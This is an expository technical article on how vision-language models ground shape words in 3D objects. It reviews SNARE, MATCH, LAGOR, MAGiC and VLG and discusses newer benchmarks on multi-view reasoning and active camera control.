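Researchers still use ShapeTalk, but for editing shapes. *Blended Point Cloud Diffusion for Localized Text-guided Shape Editing* (2025) uses its phrases as instructions and partly relies on CLIP to measure whether the edited object matches them. CLIP seems poorly suited to this, since its zero-shot choices on ShapeTalk were barely better than guessing. Averaging over many edits may still reveal large differences between methods.

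Sun and colleagues list only one SNARE result for a model that answers in words, BLIP-2 from 2023. It scored 51.5% overall, zero-shot on the validation set, which is practically the same as guessing. This result is doubtful evidence that such models cannot connect words with shape, because at least one of the reported figures must be wrong. The scores were 51.2% for visual phrases and 50.9% for blindfolded ones, and an overall score cannot be higher than both of its parts.

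They also don't describe what they asked BLIP-2 or how they showed it two objects with several views each. A model that always answers "the first one" would score about 50% however well it understood the phrases. Zero-shot CLIP reached 74.5% on the same validation set, so the pictures contain plenty of usable information. BLIP-2's score may reflect the set-up more than its understanding of shape words.

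### BOP-Refer: finding an object and measuring it

The newest models do have scores on a related task. *BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, November 2026) tested 17 vision-and-language models on 1,400 real images of everyday and industrial objects. Each image comes with a phrase for one or more of the objects, such as "the biggest mug". Two models wrote the phrases, and human reviewers rewrote or discarded those that were wrong or ambiguous. The tested models had to draw a flat box around each object the phrase referred to and, in a separate task, give a 3D box with the object's position, size and orientation.

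The score depends on how well a model's box overlaps with the correct one, measured as the volume (or area) the boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. This is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not touch. The score averages over several thresholds for what counts as correct, from 0.50 to 0.95 for flat boxes and from 0.05 to 0.50 for 3D boxes. A box drawn at random would score close to zero. The main results include no human score. These are the results for the strongest model from each of three companies:

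| Model | Flat box | 3D box | 3D box, distance given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 72.6% | 12.4% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.0% | 5.3% | 49.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 3.0% | 60.1% |

The flat-box scores understate how often these models find the right object, because the stricter thresholds also require precise box edges. At a threshold of 0.50, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.1%. In the 3D task, all three models boxed a clearly different object for at most 2.5% of the phrases.

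They mostly fail at judging distance and size. For phrases about a single object, the centre of the 3D box was typically within 0.6 degrees of the right direction from the camera, but its distance was off by 7 to 18% and its size by 7 to 15%. These are median errors, and they are enough to ruin the overlap. Take a cube with side $s$ and a box of exactly the right size and orientation, but shifted by $D$ along one of the cube's axes. Their overlap is

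$$\frac{s-D}{s+D}$$

A box can be shifted by at most 0.6 of its side and still reach 0.25. A typical object in the test is about as large as an 8.1 cm cube and is 77.6 cm from the camera, so the estimated distance must be within 4.9 cm, or 6.3%, of the true distance. Gemini 4 Carbon was this accurate for 45% of its boxes, Claude Opus 5.5 for 26% and GPT-6 Astra for 20%.

A single picture doesn't determine an object's size or distance, since an 8 cm mug at 80 cm takes up as much of the image as a 10 cm mug at one metre. A model has to know how large such objects usually are, or compare them with something else in the scene. When Hodan and colleagues supplied the true distance, the 3D scores rose to between 49.5% and 60.1%. Supplying the correct flat box instead raised them by less than 2 points, so finding the object was not the main difficulty.

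None of this means that the models fail to understand "wide handle", because judging whether one handle is wider than another on a similar mug requires proportions, not centimetres. The good flat-box scores don't show that the models understand such phrases, either. BOP-Refer's phrases can single out an object by its appearance, position or function, or by comparison with other objects. In "the rightmost T-shaped bracket", for example, the position might be enough to find the bracket without the shape.

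Older models did much worse at drawing flat boxes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 4.6%, though both came out within the same year as their successors. Hodan and colleagues suggest that developers had previously paid little attention to this skill. Claude probably already knew what a mug is and learned in those few months to report where one is in the picture.

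## Does seeing more sides of an object close the gap?

Extra views help on SNARE, but for the simplest models they close only a small part of the gap to people. Thomason and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP and MATCH, the small network trained on top of CLIP, with one, two and eight views of each object. These are the test-set scores, where guessing gives 50% and the unanimous human score is 91.2%:

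| | One view | Two views | Eight views | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 67.0% | 68.6% | 70.9% | 16% |
| MATCH | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 5% |

The last column divides the gain from one view to eight by the distance between the one-view score and the human score. For CLIP, this is

$$\frac{70.9-67.0}{91.2-67.0}=\frac{3.9}{24.2}\approx 16\%$$

Measured against people's per-vote accuracy of about 96%, the share of the gap closed by extra views falls to 14% for CLIP and 4% for MATCH. Training on SNARE's phrases helps much more than extra views. With a single view, MATCH is already 8.8 points ahead of CLIP, more than twice what CLIP gains from seven more views.

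MATCH gets nearly all of its gain from the second view, as we would expect if extra views mainly reveal hidden parts. The body of the thin-handled mug from earlier hides the handle over a 60-degree range of directions, so a single random view misses the handle one time in six. Two of the eight views fall in that range a third of the time, and a random draw of two picks exactly those views one time in 28. Two random views therefore both miss the handle only one time in 84, which leaves almost nothing for a third view to reveal.

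The size of the gain is harder to explain. With one random view of each mug, at least one of the two handles is out of sight 31% of the time. A model that judged handles perfectly when it could see both, and guessed otherwise, would gain about 15 points from extra views on phrases about handles. MATCH gained 0.7 points on SNARE as a whole. Either few of SNARE's phrases depend on a part that a single view can hide, or MATCH uses the views that show those parts poorly.

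### What a model loses when it merges views

MATCH may make poor use of its views, partly because it merges them by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value at each position of the view vectors. This reduces the 4,096 numbers in eight views to 512, with no record of which view each number came from. If one position were high when a handle was visible and another were high when something looked narrow, the merged vector would not show whether both features appeared in the same view. Real CLIP vectors are not this tidy, but max-pooling them causes the same problem.

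| | Handle visible | Looks narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Mug A from the side | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mug A from the back | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Mug A, merged** | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Mug B from the side | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Mug B from the back | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Mug B, merged** | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Mug A has a wide handle and a body that looks narrow from behind. Mug B has a narrow handle. Their merged vectors are identical, so a network trained on those vectors could not learn which mug has the wide handle.

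Merging also makes it hard to count across views. If a swivel chair has six wheels and each picture shows four, the largest values are still those of a chair with four visible wheels. A low value can also be informative, for instance when the back of a cabinet has no doors, but it is lost if any other view has a higher one. And because an extra view can only raise the values, one odd picture can affect the merged vector even if the other seven show something different.

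Max-pooling still has the advantages of working with any number of views in any order and keeping features that are strong in only one view. Zero-shot CLIP also uses max-pooling and gains 3.9 points, even though it was never trained on merged vectors.

### LAGOR: predicting the viewing angle

Thomason and colleagues tried to get more out of the views with LAGOR, short for Language Grounding through Object Rotation. It adds a second job to MATCH:

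1. The program draws two views of each object at random.
2. CLIP, which stays frozen, turns the views and the phrase into vectors.
3. A trained network scores how well the object's views fit the phrase, as in MATCH.
4. A second output predicts the angle from which each picture shows the object.
5. During training, errors on the choice and errors on the angles both adjust the network. In the test, only the scores for the phrase decide which object LAGOR picks.

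In outline, the combined loss is

$$L=L_{\text{choice}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{angle}}$$

where $\lambda$ stands for the weight of the angle errors relative to the choice errors. The correct angles cost nothing to obtain, since the renderings come from known directions.

Having to work out the viewing angle could plausibly help a network with shape. A handle can look narrow because it is narrow or because it points partly towards the camera. To work out the angle, the network must keep some of the information that separates these two cases.

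LAGOR's name is a little misleading, because the model doesn't rotate anything. It can't choose which two views it gets, or get another when both hide the handle. Choosing how to turn an object is a different ability, which researchers have tested in more recent models.

With two views of each object, LAGOR scored 77.0% on the test set, compared with 76.4% for MATCH with two views and 76.5% for MATCH with all eight. It beat eight-view MATCH by 0.4 points on visual phrases and 0.7 on blindfolded ones. But its improvement over two-view MATCH closed only 4% of the gap between that model and people.

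Is the difference more than luck? LAGOR and eight-view MATCH each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points over ten training runs. From these figures, Welch's t-test gives

$$t=\frac{77.0-76.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2/10+0.5^2/10}}\approx 2.2$$

and a p-value of about 0.04. Against two-view MATCH the p-value is about 0.015, if that model's scores varied by the same amount. These are the author's own calculations from the published averages, and rounding matters a great deal here: the unrounded figures for eight-view MATCH could give a p-value anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.12. The advantage over two-view MATCH is reasonably convincing, while the advantage over eight-view MATCH is borderline.

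Such a test also accounts only for random variation between training runs. The published code starts LAGOR from an already trained MATCH network and trains it further, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the angles. On the validation set, LAGOR beat eight-view MATCH by 0.4 points overall and by 0.1 on blindfolded phrases, where a better understanding of 3D shape should help most.

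### Eleven trials with a robot

In the robot trial where zero-shot CLIP chose the right object in 7 of 11 cases, LAGOR did so in 9.

Eleven cases are far too few to separate the two models. LAGOR's score of 9 out of 11 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 48% to 98%, which covers most of CLIP's range. Even if LAGOR got right everything that CLIP did and two cases more, the models would differ on only those two cases. If the models were equally accurate, two such cases would both favor the same model half the time by chance. If the true accuracies were 64% and 82%, as the raw scores suggest, a test would need roughly 90 cases per model to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

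We couldn't learn much about the effect of extra views from the comparison even with more cases, because LAGOR had trained on SNARE and used two views, while CLIP had no such training and used one. On SNARE's test set, LAGOR scores 77.0% and CLIP scores 67.0%. MATCH, a trained model, scores 75.8% with one view, so training alone accounts for 8.8 of the 10 points. The second view and the angle prediction together add the other 1.2. A fair robot trial would compare LAGOR with a trained one-view model, and the expected difference would then be far too small to detect in 11 attempts.

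### MAGiC: keeping the views apart

MAGiC, which Mitra and colleagues built in 2023, changes two things about MATCH. It merges the views later and processes both objects together instead of scoring each one separately.

CLIP first turns every picture into a vector, as before. It also gives MAGiC a separate vector for each word or piece of a word, where MATCH gets one vector for the whole phrase. MAGiC then lines up eight views of one object, eight views of the other and all the words in a single sequence, and passes it through a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. In each layer, every vector $r_i$ takes in information from all the vectors in the sequence. Without some standard details, the update is

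$$r_i'=\sum_j a_{ij}\,W r_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_l e^{q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are trained transformations of $r_i$ and $r_j$, and $d$ is their length. The weight $a_{ij}$ determines how much vector $j$ contributes to the update of vector $i$. For the phrase "thin handled mug", the vector for a picture that shows mug A's handle can take in information from the word "thin" and from a picture that shows mug B's handle. MAGiC max-pools the eight updated vectors of each object only after three such layers, then computes a score from the result. By then, each view's vector can already reflect whether that view shows a thin handle, so pooling loses less information.

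MAGiC has only 3.6 million trainable parameters because CLIP stays frozen. Training randomly hides 10% of the views and 20% of the words so that the model doesn't depend on any single view or word.

Mitra and colleagues wanted the order of the objects not to matter, so the sequence has no marker for which object a picture belongs to. This choice seems odd because the transformer has to work out from appearance alone which of the 16 pictures belong together, and SNARE pairs similar objects by design. This may limit how well MAGiC compares the objects, though Mitra and colleagues did not test a version with markers.

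MAGiC scored 81.7% on the test set, with 87.7% on visual phrases and 75.4% on blindfolded ones. It closed 35% of the gap between eight-view MATCH and the unanimous human score, using the same pictures and version of CLIP as MATCH.

To find out where the improvement came from, Mitra and colleagues removed parts of MAGiC. "Without object context" means that MAGiC scores each object separately. "Without multi-view context" means that it merges the views before the transformer and not after. These are validation scores, averaged over ten runs:

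| | Visual | Blindfolded | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGiC in full | 92.1% | 81.3% | 86.8% |
| Without object context | 91.1% | 79.4% | 85.3% |
| Without multi-view context | 91.0% | 79.5% | 85.3% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 78.2% | 84.4% |
| MATCH, as Mitra and colleagues trained it | 90.6% | 77.0% | 83.9% |
| The same MATCH with object context | 90.5% | 76.8% | 83.7% |

Compared with the version that has neither kind of context, adding one alone gains 0.9 points, whichever it is, and adding both gains 2.4. Each seems to make the other more useful, perhaps because comparing two handles is easier while the pictures are still separate. Using both adds 3.1 points on blindfolded phrases and 1.6 on visual phrases.

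The table also shows that only 2.4 points of MAGiC's 4.6-point lead over the original MATCH come from keeping the views apart and comparing the objects. The original MATCH scored 82.2% on the validation set. When Mitra and colleagues trained MATCH themselves, it scored 83.9%, a gain of 1.7 points without any change to how it handles views or objects. MAGiC without either kind of context scored another 0.5 points higher, which is within the variation between runs.

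### How much comes from views, and how much from comparison?

The version of MAGiC in the row "without multi-view context" still receives all eight views and differs only in merging them earlier. To measure how much the views themselves help, Mitra and colleagues retrained MAGiC with fewer of them. With four views it scored 85.4% on the validation set, and with two it still beat LAGOR and eight-view MATCH. With one view it scored about 82%, according to Sun and colleagues, who read the figure off Mitra and colleagues' graph.

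Reducing MAGiC's eight views to one lowers its score by about 4.8 points, while removing the comparison between the objects lowers it by 1.5. By this rough measure, the extra views contribute about three times as much to the full model as the comparison does.

The small contribution from comparison makes sense, because a model that scores the two mugs separately still compares them when it picks the higher score. If its score rises steadily with the width of the handle, it will pick the mug with the wider handle without processing the two together. DA4LG also scores each object separately, and its test result is practically the same as MAGiC's. In MATCH, adding the other object to the input changed nothing, so a small network working on merged vectors may not be able to use that information.

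Sun and colleagues also list one-view scores for other models, and these show that models differ widely in how much they gain from extra views. VLG in the table is the model by Corona and colleagues that adds an estimate of the object's 3D shape. The last column again gives the share of the gap that the extra views close, measured against the unanimous human score of 92.3% on the validation set.

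| Validation set | One view | All views | Gain, visual | Gain, blindfolded | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 71.1% | 74.5% | 4.7 | 2.2 | 16% |
| MATCH | 80.9% | 82.2% | 0.8 | 1.9 | 11% |
| VLG | 81.8% | 84.9% | 1.9 | 4.3 | 30% |
| DA4LG | 83.8% | 86.8% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 35% |
| MAGiC | about 82% | 86.8% | not listed | not listed | about 47% |

The trained models gain more on blindfolded phrases than on visual ones, as one would expect if extra views reveal parts of the object. CLIP gains more on visual phrases, probably because extra views mainly help it recognise the object and its colours, where a single unusual view can lead to mistakes.

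DA4LG achieves its gain with max-pooling too, but it first gives more weight to the views that fit the phrase. If the phrase mentions a handle, the picture that shows the handle can count for more, which avoids some of the loss in MATCH. So a small gain from extra views, as in MATCH, is partly due to how the model combines them. But even with all eight views, MAGiC remains 5.5 points below the unanimous human score on the validation set and 9.5 below it on the test set, where the categories are more varied.

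MAGiC's accuracy also stayed nearly the same when Mitra and colleagues gave it information about the viewing angles. They put the views in a fixed order, in steps of 45 degrees, and marked each one with its place in that order. The result is another sign that these models don't assemble the pictures into an accurate 3D shape. It is compatible with LAGOR's small gain, because LAGOR had to work out the angles rather than being told them.

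The benefit shrinks further with less familiar pictures. In Sun and colleagues' simulator test, models got either one picture from above or five from different directions. CLIP rose from 54.9% to 55.4%, MATCH from 59.7% to 60.5%, LAGOR from 60.2% to 61.3% and DA4LG from 62.6% to 63.9%. A view from directly above hides most of a chair's legs, for example, so the four extra pictures should have helped more.

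### Do current models make better use of extra views?

All the SNARE models above rely on older image encoders, mostly the 2021 version of CLIP. Models that answer in words can take several pictures at once, and the newest ones are clearly better at combining them. In *MultiView-Bench*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2026) showed 15 models an arrangement of simple objects with coloured rods marking the three axes. The models had to state whether one object's position relative to another was plus, minus or zero on each axis. With 27 possible answers, guessing is right 3.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues list no human score.

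| | One view | Six views |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.8% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 12.7% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.3% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 63.3% |

All eight of the newer models improved with six views, by 25.5 points on average. Five of the seven older ones improved, by 12.2 points on average. Some improvement was almost guaranteed because a single picture leaves depth uncertain, yet GPT-4o did not benefit. The task involves positions rather than shape words, but the results make it likely that a current model would gain more from SNARE's eight views than MATCH did.

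*SSMNBench* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows people's use of extra views more clearly. The test has four-choice questions about photographs of people and objects from several cameras. Some questions need at least two of the pictures, and Guo and colleagues asked these with one necessary picture missing and then with all of them. People's accuracy rose 31.2 points, from 61.8% to 93.0%. GPT-5.2 rose from 38.1% to 42.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 41.9% to 44.0%.

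On questions that one picture was enough to answer, adding three more lowered GPT-5.2's score from 47.5% to 42.4%. People's scores barely changed with two extra pictures, going from 93.8% to 93.3%.

The models gained much less from the missing picture than many models gained from extra views in *MultiView-Bench*. The age of the models can't be the main reason, because GPT-5 gained 36.3 points in *MultiView-Bench* while the newer GPT-5.2 gained only 4.3 on Guo and colleagues' questions. One difference is that Guo and colleagues supplied a single missing picture, while Zhang and colleagues added five. Guo and colleagues' photographs are probably harder too, because a model has to recognise that a half-hidden person in one picture is the same as someone in another. Zhang and colleagues' scenes contain a few plain shapes and visible axes.

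More recent models still have trouble counting across pictures. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) asked four models to count objects in scenes shown from two to six viewpoints. Every model's accuracy rose at first but peaked before the sixth view. When models counted across two pictures, their answers matched the larger of the separate counts much more often than the sum. The larger count is right when both pictures show the same objects but wrong when each shows different ones. It would also be wrong for the swivel chair, which has six wheels but shows four at a time. The models make an error similar to the one caused by max-pooling, even though they have no max-pooling step that forces this answer.

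The trouble may be in working out what the views have in common. *3ViewSense* (2026) gave models a description of an arrangement's front, left and top views along with the usual picture. Most models improved, most of all at counting partly hidden blocks, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy more than tripled on one test. However, several open models got worse.

For single objects, the benefit of more views also depends on the question. *PointQ-Bench* (2026) had four open models inspect synthetic objects and 3D scans of real ones for defects. With six views instead of one, the models were 4.1 to 5.5 points better at grading how usable an object was, but worse at answering yes-or-no questions about defects, by 1.8 points on real objects and 7.5 points on synthetic ones. The number of views explained less than 5% of the variation in each task, far less than the choice of model and the source of the object.

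## Can current models choose which side to look at?

In the tests so far, researchers decided which views a model received. A robot in a kitchen has to decide for itself, and an extra view only helps if it shows what is missing. If mug B's thin handle points away from the camera, a slightly different angle may leave it hidden, while a quarter turn will always bring it into view. The decision is a loop:

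1. Look at the object.
2. Judge whether the views so far settle the question.
3. If they do, answer. If they don't, choose a move that should reveal the missing part, and return to step 1.

In 2021, Thomason and colleagues proposed a learned policy for SNARE as future work. The policy would weigh how much each rotation should help to tell the objects apart against the time the robot needs to carry it out. After each view, it would either get another view or guess. The model they built, LAGOR, received random views.

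How much a good choice helps depends on how many directions show the evidence. If a share $p$ of all views show it, then $n$ random views include at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For the thin handle, $p$ is 5/6, so a single random view is usually enough. If a mark on the underside is visible in only one view in 20, ten random views have just a 40% chance of showing it. A model that chooses to look underneath needs only one view.

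A model that has to choose which side of an object to look at can fail because it doesn't notice that evidence is missing, moves to an unhelpful viewpoint, or misreads the new view. An overall success rate doesn't distinguish these failures. Researchers can isolate misreading by giving the model a good view and counting the remaining errors. They can isolate movement by having the model move and a second model answer. They can also test whether a model notices missing evidence by including questions that can't be answered from any available view.

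### Turning and inspecting a single object

*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 17 interactive tasks. In one task, a model has to turn a 3D object to within 10 degrees of a target orientation. It can rotate the object about three axes or stop, and has 20 steps in the easy setting. If the tolerance $\theta$ applies to the total angle, a random orientation succeeds with probability $(\theta-\sin\theta)/\pi$, or about one time in 3,500.

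The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in 46.6% of attempts across all the easy tasks and 26.0% across the hard ones. These averages include mazes and jigsaws, so they don't specifically measure how well models turn objects. When turning objects, models often repeated the same rotation instead of making smaller corrections. For example, a model that turns an object in 30-degree steps about one axis can never get closer than 15 degrees to a target 45 degrees away. Models also stopped early or failed to react when the object was already aligned.

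This fits the finding in *Rotated, but How Far?* that models usually detect a rotation but judge its size poorly. The task doesn't test whether a model knows which side it needs to see to answer a question, because the task specifies the target orientation. We also can't tell from a failure whether the model chose a bad rotation or misread the result of a good one.

*3DHarnessBench* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models can choose which side to look at. Seven models had to rebuild 100 objects by writing code for Blender, a 3D modelling program. In one setting, a model received four fixed views, 90 degrees apart. In another, it controlled the camera and could zoom in or return to a part while building its copy. The scores below measure how similar the copy is to the original, using embeddings from a separate 3D model called Uni3D. A score of 1 means the embeddings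 are identical. The main results include no human score.

| | Four fixed views | Views the model selects | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.748 | 0.871 | +16.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.713 | 0.819 | +14.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.745 | 0.823 | +10.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.764 | 0.832 | +8.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.768 | 0.809 | +5.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.753 | 0.691 | −8.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.577 | 0.482 | −16.5% |

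Five models clearly did better when they controlled the camera, but it is less clear that choosing good views helped them. They could take more than four pictures, and there was no comparison with the same number of random pictures. They also had more freedom to revise their copies.

A model that controls the camera also knows where each picture was taken from, which can help on its own. In a side test on ten objects, adding the camera positions to four fixed views raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 0.704 to 0.839, a larger gain than it got from controlling the camera in the main test. MAGiC, however, had gained almost nothing from information about viewing angles.

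Liu, Gong and colleagues also looked into why the two weakest models got worse, again with ten objects:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Four fixed views | 0.761 | 0.620 |
| Views the model selects | 0.678 | 0.372 |
| The same, with standardised display settings | 0.732 | 0.615 |
| Views that Fable 5 selected | 0.761 | 0.490 |

MiniMax M3 recovered almost completely when the software standardised the display before each screenshot, so its main problem was taking usable pictures rather than choosing the wrong side. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected little and tended to finish early. It did better with Fable 5's views, but only returned to its own score with four fixed pictures, so it probably also made poor use of what it saw. Ten objects are too few to say how much each cause contributed.

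### Searching a room

Most of the other tests take place in whole rooms, where a model also has to find the object and move around furniture. Failing these tests is therefore only weak evidence about whether the same model could turn a mug sensibly. Most of the questions are about labels, states, counts and positions, and few are about shape.

*E3VS-Bench* (Sakamoto, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that can be answered only from certain viewpoints, such as where the eggs in a carton come from. The test has 2,014 episodes in 99 digital reconstructions of real rooms. A model can move the camera up to 25 times, in steps of 25 cm or 30 degrees, and can also raise, lower or tilt it. The researchers removed questions that GPT-5.1 could answer without a picture or from the starting view.

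GPT-5.1 then answers each question from the last view that a model reaches, whichever model did the moving. A judge model scores the answer from 1 to 5. The best of the eight models was Gemini 3.0 Flash:

| | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Receives a view that shows the answer | 3.60 | 4.12 |
| Starts at such a view and may move | 3.41 | not tested |
| Starts elsewhere and has to find one | 2.79 | 3.53 |
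| Moves at random | 2.28 | not tested |

Gemini's moves achieved 39% of the possible improvement over random moves (0.51 of 1.32 points). The gap between Gemini and people is 0.74 points when they have to find the view and 0.52 points when they are given it. By this rough calculation, about 70% of the gap comes from reading the view and putting the answer into words, and surprisingly little comes from movement. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with human ratings, so differences of a few tenths of a point are uncertain.

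The run that starts at a good view also tests whether a model stops when it has enough evidence. The first view already provides that evidence, but Gemini 3.0 Flash took 6.6 steps on average before answering, and Qwen3-VL-8B took 12.1. This run can't measure the opposite error, failing to notice that evidence is missing.

*Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides results for newer models and a better comparison with random movement. Its test, ActSpace-Bench, has 994 questions about distances and directions in 72 scanned indoor scenes. A model can take up to 40 steps but keeps only its first picture and the latest eight. The table compares the model's own exploration with a random walk and with the shortest route past all the evidence. Guessing would score 26.2%, and people scored 82.5% when given the right views.

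| | Own exploration | Random walk, same memory | Random walk, all pictures kept | Ideal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 61.7% | 70.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7% | 43.2% | 61.8% | 89.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45.2% | 43.2% | 55.6% | 75.3% |

With the same memory, Opus scored 12.3 points higher than the random walk and Sol scored 25.5 higher, so both models choose useful moves. When given the right views, both matched or exceeded people, so misreading is no longer their main problem. Having to find the evidence and keep it in memory still lowers Opus's score by 11.6 points and Sol's by 21.0. There is no score for people exploring on their own, so it is unclear how much of this loss people would avoid.

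For 63 of the questions, the researchers had removed every view of an object that the question asked about, so the correct response was that the answer could not be determined. People gave this response 81.8% of the time and GPT-6.1 Terra 84.1%, but Opus never did while exploring. Opus sometimes noticed the missing evidence. In 37.4% of its episodes, it wrote that it had never seen an object, then answered anyway. The scoring encouraged guessing, since declining an answerable question earned nothing and a guess might earn something. A robot would need a different rule, because a wrong guess could lead it to fetch the wrong object.

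Stopping too early is common in other tests too. In *RoboQuest* (2026), models most often failed because they stopped exploring before they had inspected the whole scene. In about a tenth of the failures, the model made a decision before it had seen the necessary evidence. *ESI-Bench* (2026) attributes most failures to poor choices of action and fewer to weak perception. The poor choices led to poor views and then to further errors.

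### What training adds

In *Toward Ambulatory Vision*, Koo, Choi and colleagues (2025) isolated movement most cleanly. They showed a model a view that did not show the answer to a question but included a clue, such as the table a laptop stands on. The model had to reply with a single move: a turn, a distance to walk and a second turn. A separate model then answered the question from the new view.

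Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, was trained on 1,867 examples from synthetic rooms. It was first trained to reproduce the correct moves, then by trial and error, with a reward whenever the separate model could answer correctly from the view Qwen had chosen. All the training questions asked whether an object was present, while the tests also covered counting and the state of objects. The score is accuracy in the synthetic rooms and, in the real ones, a judge model's rating converted to a percentage.

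| | Synthetic rooms | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|
| No move | 42.4% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 50.2% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5 | 72.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained | 83.7% | 70.7% |
| View known to show the answer | 84.9% | 78.1% |

In the synthetic rooms, the trained model achieved 97% of the possible improvement over not moving. In real rooms it achieved 62%, about twice as much as GPT-5, while the untrained model's moves made the view worse on average. So a small model can learn much of this skill from little data. But the test always requires a move, so it doesn't show whether the model would detect on its own that it needs one.

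Sakamoto, Azuma and colleagues (2026), in *Rendering-Free Lookahead for Question-Guided Active Vision*, trained a model for the longer searches of *E3VS-Bench*. In the training rooms, a program rendered the view that each possible move would lead to. A frozen copy of Qwen3.6-27B then judged whether that view $o$ was enough to answer the question $q$. The difference between its raw scores $\ell$ for "yes" and "no" gives a number between 0 and 1:

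$$\mathrm{Ans}(o,q)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_{\text{Yes}}-\ell_{\text{No}})}}$$

A second copy learned to predict this number for each move, using only the question and recent views. Its training also took into account results two moves ahead, since a useful first move may not reveal anything right away. In a new room, the model takes the move with the highest predicted number.

This raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 2.14 to 3.05, compared with 2.81 for GPT-5.1. A different judge scored these answers, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier *E3VS-Bench* results.

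The untrained model was already fairly good at recognising a useful view. On average, it rated starting views 0.33 and views that showed the answer 0.69. But when it had to predict which move would lead to such a view, it scored only 2.04, slightly worse than when it simply picked a move. This model therefore had more trouble predicting the result of a move than judging the view it had.

The model was still poor at choosing where to stop, because the training covered only the moves. When Sakamoto and colleagues took the answer from the most promising view along the route instead of the last one, the score rose from 3.05 to 3.16. A version that could render the next views before moving scored 3.19, so most of the gap between 3.05 and 3.19 came from stopping in the wrong place.

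### Moving a real camera, or asking

The same trained model controlled a camera on a robot arm. Over three questions with ten trials each, it averaged 3.0 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5.1 and 1.4 for the untrained model. GPT-5.1 did better than the trained model on the question that required reading text on a package.

A robot that fetches things can also ask the user. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, let Qwen3.7-Plus choose between moving the camera, asking a question and selecting an object. Moving the camera helps when the evidence is out of sight. But if both mugs turn out to have wide handles, only the user can say which one to bring.

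The experiment compared four methods in nine tabletop scenarios, with one trial of each. The robot that could move its camera selected the right object in all nine. Two versions that could ask questions but not move the camera were right in seven, and a version that could do neither was right in two. Questions alone failed in the two scenarios where the requested medicine box was outside the initial view. In five others, the box or book was in view but a detail was hard to see, and moving the camera only saved the user from answering a question.

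Nine successes in nine trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 66%. Because the full method never failed, the trials also can't be used to separate the three causes of failure. The decisive details were mostly printed words, and none of the nine requests depended on the shape of a part. One to three views were enough in eight scenarios, but the robot took 16 to find the volume marker on one of two books with the same title.

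## Does 3D input or 3D training close the gap?

3D input has closed only a small part of the gap on SNARE. Training on many views of the same scene has brought one vision model to human level at matching shapes, but the test used no words. Some language models take 3D points directly as input, but they can do well on many of their tests without relying much on shape.

### VLG: adding a rough 3D reconstruction

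MATCH has to get everything it uses about an object's shape from CLIP's vectors. In 2022, Corona and colleagues gave a similar model a 3D reconstruction as well. Their model, VLG, works as follows:

1. CLIP encodes the eight views and the phrase, and a small network combines them, much as in MATCH.
2. LegoFormer, a network trained to reconstruct objects from several pictures, turns the same views into a voxel map. This is a grid of small cubes that records which cubes the object fills.
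3. A transformer takes in the map, in compressed form, together with a vector for each word. The word "legs" can therefore draw on the pieces of the map that contain legs.
4. A trained network turns the results of steps 1 and 3 into a score for the object.

The grid measures 32 by 32 by 32 cubes, and LegoFormer builds it from 12 pieces. Each piece consists of three lists of 32 numbers, one for each axis. The value of the cube at position $(a,b,c)$ is

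$$V_{abc}=\sum_{k=1}^{12}x_{k,a}\,y_{k,b}\,z_{k,c}$$

If each list is 1 over one stretch and 0 elsewhere, the product is 1 only inside a box. A plain chair would need six such boxes, for the seat, the back and four legs. LegoFormer learns its own pieces, which need not be neat boxes like these.

The grid is too coarse for some shape words. If a 96 cm tall chair fills the grid, each cube is 3 cm across, and legs 3 cm and 4 cm thick may look the same. The grid shows a mug that measures 12 cm with its handle in finer detail, because each cube is less than 4 mm across.

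VLG gets no extra information about the object, since the reconstruction comes from the same eight views. It benefits only from what LegoFormer learned about 3D shape from ShapeNet. SNARE's objects also come from ShapeNet, so Corona and colleagues kept the test objects out of LegoFormer's training data. LegoFormer still trained on similar synthetic models, and its reconstructions of real kitchen objects would probably be worse.

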